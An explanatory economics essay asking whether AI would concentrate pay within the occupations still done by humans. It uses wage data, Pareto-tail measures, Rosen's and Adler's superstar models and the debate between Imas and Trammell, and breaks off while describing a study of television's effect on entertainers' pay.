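# Will AI concentrate earnings in the occupations left to humans?

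## What the question asks and how concentrated pay is measured

Suppose artificial intelligence (AI) comes to do most of the work that people now do for pay, but singers and nurses keep their jobs. Audiences want to hear a person, and patients want, or the law requires, a person at the bedside. Pay may still be distributed differently in the two occupations. One recording can reach any number of listeners, so a few singers may take most of what listeners spend while thousands of others earn very little. A nurse can look after only so many patients in a shift, so pay among nurses may stay within a narrow range. Economists call a market like the singers' winner-take-all, meaning that small differences in performance or luck produce very large differences in income. The question is how far the work left to humans would come to resemble the singers' market.

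Musicians and singers have a similar median wage to registered nurses, but their pay varies more. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Musicians and Singers* profile gives a median wage of $42.45 an hour for May 2024 (half of workers earn more, half less), and the bureau's *Registered Nurses* profile gives $45.00. The lowest-paid tenth of musicians and singers earned less than $18.68 an hour and the highest-paid tenth more than $105.44, so the upper cut-off was 5.6 times the lower. For nurses, the cut-offs were $66,030 and $135,320 a year, a ratio of about two.

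Even the 5.6 is probably too low. The wage survey leaves out the self-employed, who hold 47% of musicians' and singers' jobs and probably include both touring headliners and people who sing in bars on Fridays. Hourly figures also leave out the weeks without work between engagements. Concert receipts show some of what is missing. In *Rockonomics*, Connolly and Krueger (2005) used box-office reports that venue managers send to the trade magazine Pollstar, and found that the top 1% of performers took 56% of US concert revenue in 2003. That revenue is counted before promoters and crews are paid, so it is not the performers' income, but no wage table for nurses shows anything close to that concentration.

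### Three kinds of inequality

People who argue about AI and inequality often conflate three kinds of inequality. The first is among people in the same occupation, such as the stadium act and the wedding singer. The second is between occupations. American nurses averaged $101,420 a year in May 2025 and customer service representatives $46,590, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Annual mean wages for the largest occupations, May 2025*. The third is between workers and the owners of capital, whose income comes from shares, property or businesses.

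Inference Magazine's *Will there be extreme inequality from AI?* separates two scenarios, one in which some people's wages pull far ahead of other people's and one in which all income goes to the owners of capital. This distinction is useful, but the first scenario combines pay gaps within an occupation, such as between a star singer and a wedding singer, with gaps between occupations, such as between nurses and call-centre workers. These gaps need not move together, since nurses can earn twice as much as call-centre workers while earning much the same as one another.

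Whether AI will concentrate earnings in the occupations left to humans is mainly a question about pay within an occupation. The other two inequalities decide how much the answer matters, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the labour share, the part of national income that goes to people for their work, is 60%. Performers receive 5% of all pay, and the top 1% of performers take 60% of that. These top performers then receive 0.6 × 0.05 × 0.6, or 1.8% of national income. If machines took over nearly all other work, so that the labour share fell to 20% and performers received half of all pay, the top 1% would receive 6% of national income, even though pay was divided among performers as before. If the labour share fell to 2% instead, with performers still receiving half of all pay, the top 1% would receive 0.6%, and the distribution of performers' pay would matter much less than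 who owns the machines. Economists disagree about how far AI would lower the labour share.

The split between labour and capital matters more because so few people own much capital. Jones (2014), in *The Macroeconomics of Piketty*, cites an estimate that the richest tenth of Americans hold about three quarters of the wealth, so any shift of income from labour to capital goes largely to that tenth. *Capital and Labor Income Pareto Exponents in the United States, 1916–2019* (Lee, Sasaki and colleagues, 2022) reproduces 2019 tax figures in which wages and salaries made up 78% of income on returns between $50,000 and $75,000, and 17% on returns of $10 million or more. The line between labour and capital income is less clear for stars, however. A singer who owns her touring company may take the reward for her own work as business income, which a count of wages alone will miss.

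### Measures of concentration

The simplest measure is the top share, which is the fraction of a group's total income that goes to its best-paid 1% or 5%. It doesn't measure how the remaining income is divided among everyone else.

The median-to-mean ratio compares the typical worker's pay with average pay. Wagedex's *Musicians and Singers Pay* (2026), which republishes the official wage data for May 2025, lists a median of $47.80 an hour and a mean of $60.46, a ratio of 0.79. The figures Wagedex republishes for nurses give a ratio of 0.96. When the ratio is near 1, a newcomer who expects to earn the average will not be far wrong. A lower ratio means that a few large incomes have pulled the average further above what the typical worker earns.

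The Gini coefficient measures inequality across the whole distribution. It is the average income gap between all possible pairs of people, divided by twice the mean income. It is 0 when everyone earns the same and approaches 1 when one person in a large group earns everything. One can also calculate it from a Lorenz curve, which plots the share of income going to the poorest 10%, 20% and so on. Krueger (2018), in *The Economics of the International Live Music Business*, drew such curves for concert revenue worldwide. In 1987 the top 1% of artists took 40% of revenue and the top 5% took 75%; by 2017 the figures were 60% and 85%. Connecting those points with straight lines gives a Gini of about 0.71 for 1987 and 0.82 for 2017. The true values must be at least as high, because a Lorenz curve cannot rise above those lines.

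Two occupations can have the same Gini even if their top earners receive very different shares of income. If half of an occupation earns nothing and the other half earns equal pay, the Gini is 0.5 and the top 1% receive 2% of the income. In another distribution with a Gini of 0.5, shown in the third row of the table below, the top 1% receive about 22%. Studying superstar pay therefore requires measuring earnings at the top directly.

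### The Pareto tail

For very high incomes that measure is usually the Pareto tail, named after Vilfredo Pareto, who found the pattern in European tax records in the 1890s. Above some threshold, the fraction of people who earn more than an amount y is proportional to y^(-a). The tail exponent, a, describes how fast high incomes thin out, and a lower exponent means more income at the top. Doubling the income leaves one eighth as many people above it when a is 3, a quarter as many when a is 2, and about 44% as many when a is 1.2.

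The top share follows in a few steps, which Lee and colleagues set out. Let the lowest income be 1 and suppose the whole distribution is Pareto. The fraction of people who earn at least y is p = y^(-a). Their combined income, per head of the whole population, is a/(a-1) × y^(1-a). Everybody's combined income is the same expression with y set to 1, which leaves a/(a-1). Divide the one by the other, write y in terms of p, and the income share of the top fraction p is

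p^(1-1/a), for a above 1.

With a = 2 the power is one half, and the square root of 0.01 is 0.1, so the top 1% receive 10% of the income. The other measures follow from the same exponent:

| Tail exponent a | Share of the top 1% | Gini | Median-to-mean ratio | Average income above any threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 0.20 | 0.84 | 1.5 times the threshold |
| 2 | 10% | 0.33 | 0.71 | 2 times |
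| 1.5 | 22% | 0.50 | 0.53 | 3 times |
| 1.2 | 46% | 0.71 | 0.30 | 6 times |

Small differences in the exponent matter a lot near the bottom of the table. For the United States since 1985, Lee and colleagues put the exponent at around 2 for labour income and 1.2 for capital income. The labour figure is less certain because they have to assume that the people with the largest total incomes also have the largest wages, an assumption they call suspect. Surveys tend to give higher exponents, which make incomes look more equal, probably because rich people answer less often or report too little. One survey-based study that Lee and colleagues cite found a median exponent of 3.35 for labour income across 52 countries.

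Jones gives a simple mechanism that produces this distribution. Suppose a person's income grows at a steady rate m throughout their career, and a constant fraction d of careers ends each year. Few careers last long, but each extra year multiplies income, so the result is a Pareto tail with exponent d/m. If 10% of singers drop out each year and the remaining singers' incomes grow by 5% a year, the exponent is 2. If incomes grow by 8% instead, the exponent falls to 1.25, and the top 1%'s share of income rises from 10% to about 40%. Income therefore becomes more concentrated when successful people's incomes grow faster or when they are less likely to be displaced.

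Real incomes follow a Pareto distribution only near the top, so the exponent measures, as *Twenty years and Counting* puts it, the weight of the super-rich among the rich and not the weight of the rich in the economy. In the United States, the top 1%'s share of income rose from 13.0% to 22.8% between 1985 and 2019, yet Lee and colleagues find no clear trend in the exponent. The rich pulled away from everyone else without becoming more unequal among themselves. The same could happen within an occupation if a thousand stars came to earn far more than a large, poorly paid remainder, and a researcher who tracked only the exponent would miss it.

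The formula also works only when a is above 1. As a falls towards 1, the power 1-1/a falls towards 0, and any positive number raised to the power 0 is 1. The top 1% would then receive all the income, and so would the top 0.1%. This happens because the average, a/(a-1), grows without limit. Any actual group of people has a finite average, but *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* shows that at such low exponents the average and the top share depend on the largest single observation, whose expected size rises with the size of the sample. Top shares measured for a thousand performers are therefore not comparable with those measured for a hundred thousand.

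This matters in practice because Connolly and Krueger estimated an exponent of 0.45 for performers' concert revenue in 2003. With that exponent, the formula gives the top 1% about 278 times the total revenue, which is impossible; the share they observed was 56%. They estimated the exponent by fitting a line to revenue against rank for all the artists in the data, including small acts. Since small acts far outnumber large ones, the slope may reflect the gaps among minor performers more than those among the stars. The observed share is therefore safer to use.

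Papers also differ in which exponent they report. The tail exponent describes how many people earn more than a given income, while the density exponent describes how thickly people cluster around that income. The density exponent is always one higher, as *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* (2025) explains. A tail exponent of 2 therefore means a top 1% share of 10%, but a density exponent of 2 corresponds to a tail exponent of 1, the breakdown point. *Rich-Get-Richer* (Strauss, Yang and Mazzucato, 2025) mixes the two measures when it compares a density exponent near 2 for creators' earnings on the membership site Patreon with tail exponents for income.

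### Two reasons why a top share rises

In a hypothetical occupation of 1,000 singers, ten stars earn $1 million each, 90 steady professionals earn $200,000 each, and the other 900 earn $30,000 each. Together they earn $55 million, and the ten stars, who are the top 1%, earn 18% of it.

If the stars' pay doubles while everyone else's stays the same, the top share rises to 31%. It also rises to 31% if the stars' pay doesn't change but 4,000 newcomers arrive who post songs in the evenings and make $1,000 a year each. The top 1% of the 5,000 singers is then 50 people, so it includes 40 of the steady professionals, while the newcomers add little to total earnings. The median falls from $30,000 to $1,000, although none of the original singers earns less.

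The concert figures may contain some of both. Connolly and Krueger found that the top 1% of performers' share of revenue rose from 26% in 1982 to 56% in 2003. But they also warn that reporting to Pollstar grew substantially during the 1980s, and that major acts were always more likely to appear in the data. Existing small acts would then enter the count as if they were new, and push the top share up. Krueger lists the same growth in coverage as a limitation of the later worldwide figures. One remedy is to track a fixed number of top earners instead of a percentage. Krueger also charts the average revenue of the 100 highest-grossing artists in constant dollars, which doesn't change when more small acts are added to the data.

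The two causes call for different judgements. If the winners have grown richer, it matters what they can do with the money, whether their gain came out of other singers' audiences, and how heavily to tax it. If the bottom has filled up, it matters who the newcomers are. Four thousand people who like to sing and have another income are not a social problem, whatever their effect on the statistics. But if those newcomers lost their old jobs to machines and are trying to live on $1,000 a year, the problem is serious, and it would be just as serious if the ten stars earned half as much.

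## Which work may stay human and how much will be spent on it

People who lose their jobs to machines can move into other work, such as singing or nursing, only if somebody still wants a person to do it. The economist Daniel Susskind asks what work would remain for people if machines did every economically useful task more productively. He expects some to survive because of comparative advantage, and because buyers may prefer that a person do the work or morality may require it. He also doubts how reliable each of these reasons is.

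### Why any work would remain

Comparative advantage means that a task should go to whoever gives up least by doing it, even if someone else would do it better. Susskind's example is the footballer Lionel Messi, who should stick to football even if he were the world's fastest knitter, because knitting would cost him his income from football. Suppose a machine can produce 100 tax returns or trim four hedges in an hour, while a person can produce one tax return or trim two hedges. The machine is better at both tasks, but in the time it takes to trim a hedge it could produce 25 tax returns, while the person could produce only half of one, so the person should trim the hedges.

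The work that comparative advantage leaves to people may not pay much. The machine could trim in half an hour the two hedges that take the gardener an hour, so nobody will pay more for the gardener's hour than for half an hour of machine time. If machines rent for $10 an hour, the gardener earns at most $5. Susskind objects that comparative advantage leaves people something to do but doesn't guarantee that they can live on the pay. In his earlier models, machines crowd workers into a shrinking set of tasks until wages fall to zero. Other economists get a better result for workers by assuming that the economy keeps creating new tasks that suit people.

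Buyers may also care how something is made or done. Visitors admire the Sistine Chapel ceiling partly because a person painted it, and spectators want to see people test human limits, which is why chess kept its audience after computers overtook the champions. A dying patient may want somebody to feel what they are going through as well as understand it. Susskind thinks machines have become good at understanding such experiences but have made no progress towards feeling them. But he warns that professionals often mistake a familiar process for what the client wants. Many people who used to see an accountant now use tax software and don't miss the conversation. Few people would insist on a human doctor no matter how much better a machine's diagnoses became. Tastes could even reverse, with listeners valuing a piece of music because a machine composed it.

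Many people also think a human ought to make certain decisions, such as sentencing a defendant or firing a weapon. Some believe that only a person can bear responsibility, others that people who judge should share the nature of those they judge. Susskind objects that better machines will leave such beliefs intact only if the beliefs don't depend on results at all. Someone who wants human judges partly because they explain their decisions well has to reconsider once a machine explains its decisions better. Philip Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch, goes further. In a 2026 conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called human judges, jurors and licensed professions "transitional", since more efficient AI-run political systems would probably out-compete the others. Still, a law that requires a human signature keeps someone employed while it remains in force.

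Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, divides work by whether the economy could keep growing without more of it. Bottleneck work has to expand with output, or its price rises without limit. His examples include producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. Supplementary work can stay fixed while everything else grows, and its price stays within bounds. He suggests the arts, hospitality, design, judicial work and perhaps academic economics as examples. In his model, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, sometimes with people alongside them, while people alone do some of the supplementary work. So many people are available for that work that wages are too low to make automation worthwhile.

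The gardener's cap applies to everybody in this model. Nobody earns more than the cost of the computing power that could do the same work. Restrepo doesn't expect this to make people poor, and wages in his model end up higher on average than before. But total income grows with computing power and wages do not, so the labour share falls towards zero. It cannot exceed

H / (Q + H),

where Q is the computing power of all machines and H is the computing power needed to replicate all human work. Restrepo puts today's machines at about 10^21 operations a second and a human brain at 10^16 to 10^18. If replicating a person's work takes as much computation as a brain performs, the world's eight billion people still far outweigh the machines, which would have to grow between 80,000-fold and 8-million-fold to bring the ceiling on the labour share down to one half. At the 10^54 operations a second that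 Restrepo cites as a possible long-run total, the ceiling would be below one part in 10^26. More efficient AI would bring the decline forward.

The result depends on H being finite, which means that enough computing power can make up for the absence of a person. Restrepo defends this assumption with the example of an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly and never tires. Some people might still insist on a human. If they are paying partly for a person's presence, no amount of computing power can replace it, and the cap on that person's wage disappears.

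### Imas's relational sector

Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, argues in *What will be scarce?* (2026) that people want a great deal of this kind of work. He calls it the relational sector, the part of the economy where human involvement is part of what people buy. He includes performers and tailors, but also nurses, teachers, therapists, childcare workers and hotel staff.

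His argument starts with AI making ordinary goods cheap, so that anyone whose income has held up can afford more. As people's real incomes rise, they spend a smaller share of their budget on some things, such as food, and a larger share on others. If those others are mostly relational, money and jobs will move into that sector. Relational services will also become more expensive compared with automated goods, because automating them would remove part of their value. As long as buyers don't cut back much in response, that raises the sector's share of spending further.

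Farming is the precedent. About 40% of American workers were in agriculture in 1900, and fewer than 2% are now. Machines made food cheap, and people ate more of it but spent a smaller share of their income on it. Imas relies here on a model in *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects* (Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, 2021), which he says attributes more than 75% of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes and the rest to changes in relative prices.

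Imas cites a 2022 survey of American households as evidence that richer people turn to relational goods. The top fifth by income spent about 4.3 times as much as the bottom fifth overall, and the ratio was much larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. Hubmer (2023), in *The Race Between Preferences and Technology*, also found that richer households devote a larger share of their total consumer spending to labour-intensive goods and services.

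But this doesn't show that they are paying for the person. A family that hires a tutor may value the relationship, or it may just want the child to pass algebra, which until recently took a human. Imas acknowledged to Patel that economists have no data on which jobs are relational, and proposed asking people how much more they would pay for a service if a human still did a particular part of it. A doctor's job might count as relational even if machines did everything except deliver the diagnosis and comfort the patient. Until someone collects such data, his figure of nearly 50 million Americans working in relational sectors is hard to interpret, because it includes everyone those sectors employ today, whether or not customers would pay to keep them.

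Imas accepts that the labour share may fall. He claims only that relational work will remain a substantial part of rich economies. Poorer countries that depend on making commodities for rich ones may have much less income to spend on such work.

### What people pay for exclusivity and for a human maker

Imas thinks demand for relational goods is hard to satisfy because people partly want what others cannot have. His evidence comes from *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion* (Imas and Madarász, 2023). In the paper's first experiment, 118 participants stated the most they would pay for a custom T-shirt. A randomly drawn price then decided who bought one, so nobody could gain by misstating their limit. In some sessions, the experimenter first rolled a die and publicly barred one to three people from bidding. The median limit among those who could still bid was $5, compared with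 $2.50 in sessions where nobody was barred.

Imas's essay says that willingness to pay "roughly doubled", which is true of that median, but the mean rose by only about 50%. In a later online experiment, the most that the median participant would pay for an art print rose from $4 to $6 when the 100 participants knew that 40 of them would have no chance to buy it. In another experiment, which gives some insight into the motive, participants offered more as the number of people who might be excluded rose, but not if they knew that those people wanted the print less than they did.

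None of this involves AI, and a company could ration machine-made prints too. The connection to AI comes from an experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel in which people bid for physical art prints. Bidders valued human-made work 44% more when it was the only copy rather than one of many, and AI-generated work 21% more. Imas suggests that people see anything a machine made as reproducible, however few copies exist. His essay gives the two percentages without a sample size, and he described the result differently to Patel, saying that for the AI print it made "no difference" whether there was one copy or 500. In both accounts exclusivity adds more value when a person made the work, but they differ on whether it adds any when AI did.

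The 44% premium for rarity is too small to stop popular artists from selling to as many people as they can, an implication for concentration that Imas doesn't draw. Suppose an artist could sell a single print for $144, or any number of copies for $100 each. Two copies bring in $200, so leaving aside printing costs, the artist earns more from a larger edition as soon as there is a second willing buyer.

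How much people care about a human maker depends on how researchers ask. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews many studies in which people liked the same painting or piece of music less when they believed a machine had made it. National Affairs' *selling advice* summarises 16 experiments with 27,491 participants in which Raj, Berg and Seamans found the same for creative writing, even when AI was said only to have helped the author. These results are mostly ratings, though, and people give up nothing by rating a work low.

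In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) used real money and found no premium for human work. Participants designed simple computer games by giving instructions to an AI coding agent, and other participants said how much they would pay to play them. An AI also designed games on its own, from a single prompt and without being able to test them. Buyers in the first study offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the human-directed ones. Games by professional designers and other creative workers also did worse than the AI's. Across the studies, the AI's lead was 6.8 cents when buyers didn't know who had designed a game and 6.0 cents when they did, and the difference between those leads could easily be due to chance.

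These findings conflict less than they appear to. Every game in the experiment involved AI, so buyers were choosing between AI with a person and AI without one. If any AI involvement puts people off, as Raj and colleagues found, it would have made both kinds of game less appealing. Players also don't encounter the designer of a one-minute game the way an audience encounters a singer. Conlon and Schwardmann doubt that their result extends to superstar markets such as music and books, but it is still discouraging for people who hope to make a living by directing AI.

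Liking human work is also different from wanting it because it is expensive. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) predicts that AI will eventually make human work a luxury that people demand more of as its price rises, but acknowledges that nobody has systematically documented this yet.

### Could labour keep its share of income?

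A few weeks before Imas's essay appeared, Trammell had published *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) with the research organisation Forethought. He begins with the best case he can make for labour. Let K be the amount of machine-produced goods a person consumes and L the amount of human-provided ones, and let the person's satisfaction be

u = 10(1 - e^(-K)) + (1 - e^(-L)).

Machines can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and people at most 1, so this person has only a mild taste for human work. But the number of machines grows while the supply of people stays fixed. As K grows, each extra unit adds less satisfaction, and eventually the value of an extra unit falls by more than half every time K doubles. Since prices follow the value of the last unit, spending on machine goods then shrinks even as their quantity grows. With L fixed at 1, labour receives 9% of spending when K is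 1, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10. In the limit, everyone who works is a performer or something similar, and people spend nearly all their income on their work.

Trammell doesn't expect this to happen, partly because other things will stay scarce too, including natural resources, unspoilt beaches, historical artefacts and products under patent. Mining alone makes up 1.2% of US output, while wages in arts, entertainment and recreation come to less than 0.6%. Some machine-made goods also keep their value as they become plentiful. An army that doubles its weapons gains little if its rival does the same, so both keep buying. A few people have aims that no amount of wealth satisfies, such as living longer or filling the universe with happy artificial minds. Rich people may also compete for status by owning more productive capital instead of hiring more servants.

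Human services also take time to enjoy, and time is limited. Suppose that spending all one's time on human-provided experiences yields 1 unit of satisfaction, and spending all of it on machine-provided ones yields N(1 - e^(-K)), where N measures their quality. Once the machine-provided total exceeds 1, people would get more from spending the time on machine-provided experiences, so they won't attend a human performance even if the ticket is free. Trammell points out that he would already pay not to watch most films. The argument seems strong for entertainment and driving. It is weaker for a friend or a nurse at a deathbed, where the other uses of the hour may not matter much, but those hours are a small part of most lives.

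His main objection is that the formula holds the list of goods fixed. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have used it to predict that people would tire of horses, cheese and yurts and spend nearly everything on singers. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones, and the share spent on singers stayed close to zero. In the formula, new inventions keep raising the 10, so people don't tire of machine-made goods. Brands have a similar history. Coca-Cola could limit the supply of its original drink as it pleased, but other companies kept inventing new drinks, and the original's share of US soda sales fell from more than 50% in 1940 to less than 20% now. AI could invent new goods as well as manufacture them.

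Trammell finds support in Hubmer's data. Richer households buy more labour-intensive goods, so growth should have raised the labour share, but the share fell in recent decades as businesses found new uses for capital. Imas is less sure that it fell, and told Patel that changes in accounting may explain the apparent decline.

Imas replies in his essay that Trammell is asking about a distant limit, while Imas is asking where spending and jobs go as AI makes commodities cheap. He adds that machine-made goods displaced artisans when most households were too poor to pay for anything better, and that today's billionaires spend heavily on handmade clothes and hand-prepared food. Trammell answers in a comment that Imas's model leaves out new goods. He writes that looking at billionaires to predict the future is like looking at a rich man in medieval England to predict how an American on $40,000 spends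 money today.

Trammell has the stronger argument about the labour share in the long run. Household surveys compare rich and poor people who can buy the same things, whereas AI will change what there is to buy. But singers don't represent the whole relational sector well. Teaching and nursing have grown into large occupations since the Middle Ages, and no one yet knows how much of that growth came from a preference for humans and how much from the lack of an alternative. A falling labour share is also compatible with a lot of well-paid work. If the economy grew tenfold while the labour share fell from 60% to 12%, total pay would still double. The distribution of that pay would matter, because Trammell notes that a few top entertainers could hold up the labour share while typical wages shrank relative to the economy.

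### Which surviving work can reach many buyers

The table below sorts the work that might stay human by why a person stays involved and by whether one person can serve many buyers. It has no row for work that stays human through comparative advantage alone, because that could be anything machines are relatively bad at, and it would change as machines change.

Some indirect evidence suggests that people are reluctant to use AI for care. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked people what they would pay each month for AI help with different parts of life. The median was $8.99 for professional support at work and $2 for mental health and emotional support. People may want a human for emotional support, or they may think AI does it badly.

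Accountable work differs because the buyer wants a guarantee. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that buyers will pay extra to a person or firm that stakes its reputation and money on a result, and that the scarce input will be the ability to check what AI has done. The number of buyers one expert can serve then depends on how much the expert must check before signing. Imas expects the work of directing AI, through prompting and monitoring, to be temporary.

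| Surviving work | Why a person stays involved | Can one person serve many buyers? |
|---|---|---|
| Performance and contest: singers, actors, athletes | The audience wants to see or hear a human do it | Yes, through recordings and broadcasts; a live show can hold only so many people |
| Care and teaching: nurses, therapists, tutors | Patients and pupils want human attention, or the law demands it | Mostly no, though a recorded lesson can reach millions |
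| Bespoke craft: tailors, furniture makers, painters of originals | Buyers value the maker and the rarity of the piece | No for originals; yes for prints and designs |
| Accountable decision-making: judges, auditors, doctors who sign off treatment | Someone has to answer for the result | Few if each case needs a proper hearing or examination; many if a quick signature on AI's work is enough |
| Directing AI: game designers, producers, supervisors of AI agents | Human judgement or taste still improves the product | Yes, since software can copy the product at almost no cost, but this work may not last |

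## How superstar pay arises, and the test of television

In *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), the economist Sherwin Rosen explained why buyers give most of their money to a few sellers who may be only slightly better than the rest. His explanation relied on two conditions. The first is that buyers can't make up for low quality with quantity, since hearing three mediocre singers doesn't replace hearing an outstanding one. The second is that one seller can serve many buyers at little extra cost, which economists call joint consumption. The second condition doesn't make a singer rich by itself, because a dull recording can reach as many buyers as a brilliant one.

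The same conditions can hold outside the performing arts. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) uses them to explain why the best-paid researchers at leading AI companies earn over ten times more than most of their colleagues. Suppose a company has enough computing power to run ten large experiments at a time. A superstar learns something from three of them, and a very good researcher from two. Hiring more very good researchers helps little, because they all learn from the same two experiments. A single discovery can also improve a product for everyone who uses it. A truck driver delivers one load at a time, and two ordinary drivers can deliver as much as one exceptional driver. Drivers at the 90th percentile of pay earn 1.4 times the median for drivers, while actors at the 90th percentile earn 4.2 times the median for actors. These figures fit Rosen's account, although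 the two occupations differ in many other ways.

### How a small lead in quality becomes a large lead in pay

A simplified version of Rosen's model, with invented numbers, shows how the conditions work. A singer of quality q charges each listener vq, where v is the market price of one unit of quality. With n listeners she takes in vqn. Serving them costs her

c × n^(1+k) / (1+k),

where c sets the general level of costs and k describes how steeply the cost of one more listener rises as the audience grows. When k is 1, doubling the audience doubles the cost of the last listener. When k is 0.1, doubling the audience raises that cost by only 7%. A low k therefore means that the scale limit, the point beyond which another customer costs the worker substantial time, effort or quality, is far away.

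The singer adds listeners until the last one costs as much as that listener pays, which happens when vq = c × n^k. Her audience is then (vq/c)^(1/k), and subtracting her costs from her revenue leaves

k/(1+k) × c^(-1/k) × (vq)^(1+1/k).

Only q differs between singers, so their incomes are proportional to q^(1+1/k). A better singer charges each listener more, which accounts for the 1 in the exponent, and serves more listeners, which accounts for the 1/k.

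| k | Extra listeners for a singer who is 10% better | Extra income | Income share of the top 1% of singers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 21% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 33% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 46% | 61% | 46% |
| 0.1 | 159% | 185% | no stable value |

The last column assumes that quality follows a Pareto distribution with a tail exponent of 6, so the best 1% of singers have only 2.2% of all the quality. Raising quality to the power 1+1/k divides the tail exponent by 1+1/k, so the exponent for incomes is 2 at k = 0.5 and 1.2 at k = 0.25. At k = 0.1 it falls below 1, so the top share has no stable value. Quality is distributed the same way in every row, and only the technology changes.

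Technology changes the ratio between singers' incomes by changing k. A change in total demand leaves that ratio the same because it acts on v, which is the same for everyone. If greater enthusiasm for live singing raised v by 50%, every singer's income at k = 0.25 would rise about 7.6-fold, but a singer who was 10% better than her rival would still earn 61% more. Costs that fall equally for all singers have a similar effect. For example, a tool that halves everyone's studio bills lowers c without changing the ratios.

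Ordinary singers' earnings can fall in absolute terms as well as relative to the star's. Suppose listeners always spend $1 million in total, and one singer is twice as good as each of 100 others. At k = 1, she takes in $38,000 before costs, and the others take in $9,600 each. At k = 0.25, she takes in $242,000 and they take in $7,600 each. At k = 0.1, she takes in $953,000 and they take in about $470 each. As the star serves more listeners, the price of quality falls, and the others have to accept the lower price without gaining much of an audience.

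The illustration makes little use of Rosen's first condition, because a singer who is half as good can still charge half as much. In Rosen's paper, listeners also give up something for each performance that doesn't depend on its quality, such as time. If an evening of their time is worth $5 and a unit of quality is worth $1, a singer of quality 10 can charge $5 and a singer of quality 11 can charge $6. A singer of quality 4 couldn't fill the hall even for free, which is Trammell's point about films he would pay not to watch. A 10% lead in quality now brings a 20% higher price, and at k = 0.25 it brings 149% more income instead of 61%.

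But competition limits what a star can earn. The formula assumes that each singer takes the price of quality as given, but when copies cost almost nothing and few singers compete, they will undercut one another. The economist Moshe Adler retells an example from Lex Borghans and Loek Groot in the handbook chapter *Stardom and Talent* (2005). Two listeners would each pay up to $1 to hear singer A and up to $2 to hear singer B. While each singer can serve only one listener, A earns $1 and B earns $2. Once copying is free, either singer can serve both. If B charged $1.50, each listener would get 50 cents more in value than they paid. A could then win both listeners by charging 25 cents, which would leave each of them 75 cents ahead. B can keep them both only by charging no more than $1 each, so she still earns $2, and A earns nothing.

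B's income stays the same only because of the numbers chosen. With the same two singers and a million listeners, B would earn $1 million. But she can never charge more than the extra value she offers over the next-best singer. If a third singer were worth $1.90 to each listener, B could charge only 10 cents, and her income would fall to $100,000. If the third singer were exactly as good, B would earn next to nothing. Adler points out that in Rosen's model, a star with equally talented rivals would be poor.

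### Stars who are no better than their rivals

Adler's earlier article, also called *Stardom and Talent* (1985), explains how such a star could be rich. He thinks many performers are good enough to be stars, and those who make it need not be better than those who don't. People enjoy a singer more when they know more about her. They learn by listening to her, reading about her and talking to friends who also listen, and such articles and friends are much easier to find when she is already popular. Each fan therefore benefits from choosing the singer whom other fans have chosen.

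Chance can decide who becomes the star. Listeners at first choose at random among equally good singers, and one singer happens to get slightly more fans. Her lead makes her more attractive to the next listeners, so it keeps growing. Artists can try to create that early lead themselves, for instance by buying copies of their own books to get onto a bestseller list, or by paying a disc jockey to play their records.

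Once a star has the fans, a rival can't win them over with a lower price, because they would have nobody to discuss the rival with. Adler adds that fans will sincerely think the star is better, because they know her songs well and are hearing the rival's for the first time.

Borghans and Groot reject this account. They argue that if many singers could become the star, each would spend money on promotion to improve her chances, and the spending would use up the star's income. Adler replies that each singer has such a small chance that she won't spend much. If 1,000 equally good singers compete for an income of $1 million, each will spend up to $1,000, and the winner will still keep at least $999,000. In his example the star stays rich, but the singers as a group may spend as much as she earns.

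To tell the two accounts apart, a researcher could measure quality independently of success and see whether the best performers earn the most. Adler's chapter reviews several attempts. William Hamlen measured the harmonic quality of singers' voices and found that singers with better voices sold more records, but that their sales differed much less than their voices did. Rosen's model requires sales to differ more than talent, so Hamlen counted this as evidence against it. Günther Schulze objected that harmonics may not be what fans of rock or folk music care about. Talent is easier to measure in sport, and a study of Italian football by Lucifora and Simmons found that players' incomes were more unequal than their talent. Adler suggests this is because spectators prefer players they already know, but Rosen's model would produce the same result.

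Another approach is to find cases where luck made someone more successful without making them better. Victor Ginsburgh and Jan van Ours found one in the Queen Elizabeth Piano Competition. The organisers assign the order of performance at random, yet the order affects the results, and pianists who do well have more successful careers afterwards. Experiments in online music markets have also found that random early success can help make a song a hit. These findings are hard to explain by talent alone. But they don't show that fans want a common culture, because concertgoers may believe that a prize-winner is the better pianist. A better test would compare how listeners respond to a singer's popularity among strangers and among their own friends. Popularity among strangers may be a sign of quality, but it doesn't give listeners people to talk to about the singer, as popularity among friends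 does.

Both theories may explain little about the pay of people who aren't stars. Candela, Castellani and colleagues studied the art market and found that Rosen's hypothesis held only for artists who earned more than the median, and that fame made no difference to artists with low incomes. They had to infer talent and fame from facts such as an artist's studies and years on the market, so the evidence about talent is weak. Still, it suggests that most artists' pay depends on something else.

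If Rosen is right, an AI tool that makes weaker singers nearly as good as the star should cut her income, because listeners will have less reason to prefer her. If Adler is right, the tool should have little effect on her income, since plenty of singers were already as good as she was.

### What happened when television arrived

Felix Koenig, an economist at Carnegie Mellon University, tested the superstar model without measuring anyone's talent. His paper *Technical Change and Superstar Effects* (2023) studies how entertainers' pay changed when television suddenly raised the limit on audience size. Before television, a successful entertainer performed to a few hundred people at a time. The first television stations had to film live and close to their antennas, because videotape did not yet exist and programmes relayed from elsewhere arrived with a poor picture. From 1941 to 1955, a new station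 therefore gave performers in its area a much larger audience.

Koenig divided the US mainland into 722 local labour markets, each a town or city and the area from which people commute to it. He used the censuses from 1940 to 1970 to follow the pay of actors, athletes, dancers, musicians and other entertainers. Using a method called difference-in-differences, he took the change in pay in areas that gained a television station and subtracted the change over the same years in areas that didn't. If entertainers everywhere earned more because Americans had more money after the war, the subtraction removes that effect.

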